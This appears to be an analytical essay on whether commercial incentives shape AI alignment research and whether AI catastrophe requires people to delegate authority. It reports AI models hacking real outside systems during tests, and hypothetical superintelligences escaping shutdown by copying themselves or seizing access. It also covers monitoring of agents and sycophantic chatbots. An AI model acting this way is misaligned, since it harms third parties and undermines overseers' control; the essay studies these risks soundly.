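Dai's claim is about which alignment methods companies scaled up after they were invented, so it is consistent with the history, which shows that companies did not invent these methods to sell products. In 2018 some of the same researchers proposed debate, and Christiano and colleagues developed a scheme in which a person works with many copies of a trusted AI system to train a stronger one. Both were meant for models too capable for people to judge without help, the case that matters most for extinction. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods like RLHF because those methods would bring benefits sooner.

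Companies therefore do favor alignment research that makes their products more useful, though this need not be harmful. RLHF was ready to use and the alternatives were speculative, so a charity with the same budget might have made the same choice. Telling whether commercial incentives or RLHF's readiness explains the choice requires looking at a method that reduces danger without improving the product.

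AI control comes close. It aims to keep a model from doing harm even if the model has goals its developer did not intend, for example by having a weaker, trusted model check its work. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it. By August 2026, Anthropic was running a similar check on its own AI agents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One system examined more than a billion agent decisions that month and blocked about 0.002% of them before they took effect. Another flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to human reviewers. Anthropic adopted these checks when agents were doing much of its work and could damage its own systems. A company would have reason to adopt them whether it feared misaligned AI or merely wanted its software to run properly.

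### How the companies have behaved

A company's spending can show whether it will fund safety research that its products do not need. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). It disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024. Jan Leike, the team's former co-lead, wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He then moved to Anthropic to continue the work.

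Leike's account is the most direct testimony for Dai's claim, because he had run the programme and described products crowding it out. He was also leaving for a competitor after a dispute, so his account is not neutral.

Anthropic has disclosed more about its spending, estimating that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week. Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure overall effort. The figure also cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of all the computing power OpenAI had secured. Even so, it is consistent with Dai's suspicion about what gets scaled up.

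Anthropic's accounts are also evidence against a simple version of the claim. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to research, model development, free users and other uses besides serving paying customers. But much of that research will produce the models it sells next.

Commercial pressure on Anthropic grew when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put the base offering at about $81 billion. A trust elects most of the board, and the founders hold a majority of votes on nearly everything else. Public shareholders therefore have almost no control and can't easily force Anthropic to cut its safety research, but the company still needs revenue to pay for larger models.

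Eleven days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A company that cared only about revenue would be unlikely to do either. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continued in the meantime. The delay is evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but much weaker evidence that it will accept a large commercial cost.

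Mowshowitz's verdict in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) is also mixed. He credits Anthropic with bold stands, some of them costly, and judges its safety culture relatively strong but inadequate.

Outsiders have begun to check the companies' own assessments. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had reached a defensible conclusion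 about its own product on inadequate grounds, which is a good reason not to leave the judgement to the company.

Anthropic allowed that criticism to appear, and in 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. In October it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI agreed to let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

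The assessors still depend on the companies' cooperation. METR says on its website that AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. The assessors mainly judge whether a company's models and safeguards are safe, not whether it funds the right research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, however, Anthropic proposed that embedded evaluators also monitor figures such as its allocation of computing power. The evaluators could then report how much computing power goes to safety research, but Anthropic would still decide the amount.

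## Whether catastrophe depends on people handing decisions to AI

Embedded evaluators can examine a company's models, but they have no say over what customers then let those models do. Dai's last argument in The Gradient is that catastrophe also depends on the choices of those customers and the society around them. She objects that the claim "AI might kill everyone if it becomes too powerful" leaves out several other conditions. People would also have to let algorithms reason about policy, business strategy or individual lives, and give AI systems direct access to resources such as the power grid and computing power. She argues that three dangers that safety researchers describe all assume people have already given up responsibility to an algorithm: an AI system that keeps demanding more resources, one that reaches its goal by a harmful shortcut, and one that deceives people about what it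 is doing.

Her second argument builds on the first. If catastrophe requires a society that trusts algorithms with important decisions, anything that encourages this trust makes catastrophe more likely. Dai thinks that warnings about extinction encourage it, because a system powerful enough to destroy humanity also sounds powerful enough to run a company or a ministry. She offers the cynical reading that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was advertising the product when he toured internationally in 2023 to discuss AI policy. She also thinks the warnings shield alignment research from criticism, since any effort looks better than none when the stakes are extinction.

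The first argument could be right even if the second is wrong, because people might hand decisions to AI to save money without having heard any warning.

### Whether access must be granted

One forum commenter rejected Dai's premise, saying that a capable enough AI would take over without anyone's trust or consent. On this view, such a system would not need a position in human institutions, so the risk depends on the chance that some team builds it rather than on how many people use AI. A country could ban AI from its courts, banks and power stations and be no safer, as long as one laboratory elsewhere kept developing it.

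So the dispute is about whether people must grant an AI system access or whether it can take access for itself. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess a very similar claim to Dai's, which they reconstruct from other sceptics' articles and interviews. The sceptics argue that before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the energy and chips it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons, and lose the ability to switch it off. At each checkpoint, they argue, people could still intervene.

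Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of the checkpoints come too late. A superintelligence could hack into military networks instead of waiting for permission. It could make money by trading, manipulate public opinion, and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to shut it down. They find the first checkpoint, not building the system at all, more promising. But it requires developers to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop, and no leading laboratory paused when the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked them to in 2023. (Uuk works for that institute.)

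Swoboda and colleagues define a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, which includes hacking and persuasion. Much of this reply follows from that definition, because a system that good at hacking and persuasion could take access that people hadn't given it. It is harder to say whether weaker systems, which will come first, could do the same.

Dai's claim also fails for deliberate misuse, whatever one thinks of superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used a repurposed drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Someone using AI to design a pathogen would not need society to trust algorithms with its decisions. Her argument is best read as covering only AI systems that escape control, which her three examples describe.

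### Access taken and access given in 2026

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. CNN reported a similar accident at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and Google confirmed that its models had done the same.

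People mistakenly gave Claude an internet connection, but nobody gave it access to the outside systems it then got into. The owners of those systems had not adopted Claude or chosen to trust it. On a small scale, this is what the commenter said a capable system could do.

Dai could answer that somebody still chose to build models that can hack and to run them on badly isolated machines. That is true, but it stretches her claim a long way. If every careless setting counts as a decision to hand over authority, then every accident with any technology involves such a decision, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to guard against. Swoboda and colleagues make the same point about the argument that human weakness lies behind all risk from AI. However, the break-ins were far from a takeover. The models were carrying out tasks that people had set, whereas the commenter's scenario requires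 a system that can also defeat everyone who tries to stop it.

Consumers are deliberately giving AI access to their accounts. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can use the accounts a user connects to browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative. The company opened them on 2 December to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

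The number of accounts doesn't show how much authority each user gave to AI, and ordering groceries requires far less authority than running the power grid. Still, within weeks, millions of people voluntarily gave AI the kind of authority Dai described.

Widespread adoption could make a takeover easier in the commenter's scenario too, because an agent that already has someone's passwords has less to steal. The commenter was therefore wrong to treat adoption as irrelevant, though Dai was also wrong to treat it as necessary for catastrophe.

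### When refusing is expensive

Some researchers who fear extinction have described a catastrophe much more like Dai's. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and no AI system plots to seize power.

Their argument starts from why economies and governments serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that the institutions depend on human work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose the income that makes businesses cater to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits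 would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people to hand decisions to AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight will lose to one that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply. Firms and workers also stop investing in the skills for a kind of work once they expect AI to take it over, which leaves fewer people able to take it back. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their influence over the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs even though the world is rich.

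Kulveit and colleagues agree with Dai that catastrophe can come through decisions people make willingly, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. They disagree with her about how much choice people have. Dai writes as if society could simply decide not to delegate decisions to AI, but a manager whose competitors have all delegated may have to choose between doing the same and going out of business.

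They also give AI's capabilities a role that Dai plays down. Their scenario works only if machines become better value than people at almost everything, so emphasising capability would not be a rhetorical trick. The scenario also doesn't depend on hype, because if cost pushes firms to delegate, they will do it even if nobody mentions extinction again.

Firms that compete can still keep human oversight if a law binds all of them, because the law removes the advantage of dropping oversight first. For instance, a country could require a human doctor to approve every diagnosis, and no hospital there would lose out to a less careful rival. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such laws would last, because companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence governments. They are reasoning about a future economy, and nobody has yet measured how strong these pressures are. But their paper explains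 better than Dai's essay why people might hand over decisions they would rather keep.

### Whether warnings advertise AI

Dai calls extinction warnings "critihype", a term from Lee Vinsel's 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. Vinsel studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. Belshaw, who wrote *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, learned the term from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the idea that Meta owns a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta can make people buy anything is repeating what Meta would like its investors to believe. A Vice podcast applied Vinsel's idea to fears that AI will wipe out humanity.

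Dai adds to Vinsel's complaint the claim that the exaggeration leads people to trust AI with decisions. It is less clear now than in 2023 that the warnings were exaggerated, because several companies' models have since broken into real systems. Dai's causal claim holds only if warnings make people think AI is more powerful and that belief makes them more willing to rely on it.

There is good evidence for the first step. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.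 The headlines about the threat to humanity raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the complaint, common in the 2023 dispute, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They found no consistent sign of it. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third, the rating rose by a negligible 0.11. People in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is evidence against distraction in individual readers, but does not show whether extinction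 talk affects funding or regulators' attention.

The experiments do not test Dai's second step. People who believe that AI could destroy humanity may be especially unlikely to let it approve mortgages. Researchers could test the step directly by showing people extinction warnings and then asking them to choose between an AI and a human adviser, but no such experiment appears to have been published.

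The nearest study points the other way. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 people in Germany a news article that stressed either the benefits or the risks of a medical chatbot. When the article described the chatbot neutrally, readers of the positive version trusted AI more, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, but the gap almost disappeared when the article called the chatbot warm or precise. In a second experiment, 868 people read about AI and jobs and then talked to a chatbot. The article's slant had no direct effect on their trust, though the negative version lowered it very slightly by making them more afraid. These articles dealt with ordinary risks such as errors and accountability. Warnings of extinction might affect people differently, because they imply that AI is immensely powerful as well as dangerous.

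Reading about AI's achievements does not automatically make people trust it either. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) had 1,491 Americans read about advances in linguistics, medicine and dating. Half the material was about AI and the rest about other science, and people trusted the AI advances less.

Dai may have had investors and governments in mind more than ordinary readers. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction were common in the news. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings caused the increase, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the fear. The warnings could still affect governments. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Swoboda and colleagues discuss, argued that doom stories encourage countries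 to race for AI. A government in such a race might give AI more authority because it feared a rival, whether or not it trusted the technology.

### From one complaint to statistical evidence

Dai proposes learning instead from places where people have already delegated decisions. She notes that an algorithm used in criminal justice might reduce the number of people in jail without changing racial disparities. Software that could in theory improve doctors' decisions may not do so in practice, because the result depends on how the hospital uses it.

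Her later research makes this more concrete. The companies know little about the harm their products do after release, and users notice problems that laboratory tests miss. But one person's bad experience could be a fluke. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) show how people could use a public database to tell a fluke from a pattern.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of a system's users but 20% of the people who report a particular harm. If everyone who suffers the harm is equally likely to report it, the group suffers it at twice the average rate. Groups may differ in how readily they report, so the method allows for that:

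relative risk ≥ β / b

Here β is how over-represented the group is among reports, and b is the most it could be over-reporting relative to the average. If a group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75 and over-reports by at most 25%, its true risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. Because b cannot be calculated from the data, someone has to make a defensible assumption about it.

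The database repeats the comparison each time a report arrives. Checking that often will eventually produce an alarming pattern by chance, so the method requires stronger evidence to account for the repeated checks and the number of groups compared.

Dai and colleagues tried this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. They checked whether any of 29 groups, defined by age and sex, appeared in the reports at least twice as often as expected. Their fastest test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 reports, on 22 February 2021, but its protection against false alarms is only approximate when there are few reports. A stricter test needed 61 reports and would have flagged the group on 23 March. Researchers originally confirmed the pattern after that, in studies that used far more data. But Dai and colleagues were working in hindsight and knew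 which side effect to look for.

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai and colleagues extend the idea to AI products. A hospital that uses an AI scribe to write up consultations could collect doctors' corrections and might discover that the scribe often makes mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its doctors and press the supplier for a fix. Dai and colleagues compare this to democracy, where citizens must be able to give consent at an election and withdraw it afterwards. The paper fills a gap in the 2023 essay, which treated delegation as something society either does or doesn't do. It gives people who can show that a system is failing a way to take decisions back.

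The statistical method cannot detect a harm that happens only once, because it needs repeated reports about the same system. Dai and colleagues expressly exclude databases of one-off, large-scale accidents, and they acknowledge that not all harms are statistical. If an AI system behaved well until it had a chance to seize control, there would be no earlier harms to count, and perhaps nobody would be left to count the later ones.

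Reports could still reveal warning signs, as pilots' reports of near misses do in aviation. Users of Dots or Muse might report agents that spent money or opened files without permission, and a rise in such reports after an update would be worth investigating before anyone gave the same model a more important job. The slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe would leave more time to collect and investigate these reports. But people only report what they experience as a problem, and the participants in Cheng and colleagues' sycophancy experiments preferred the chatbot that gave them worse advice.
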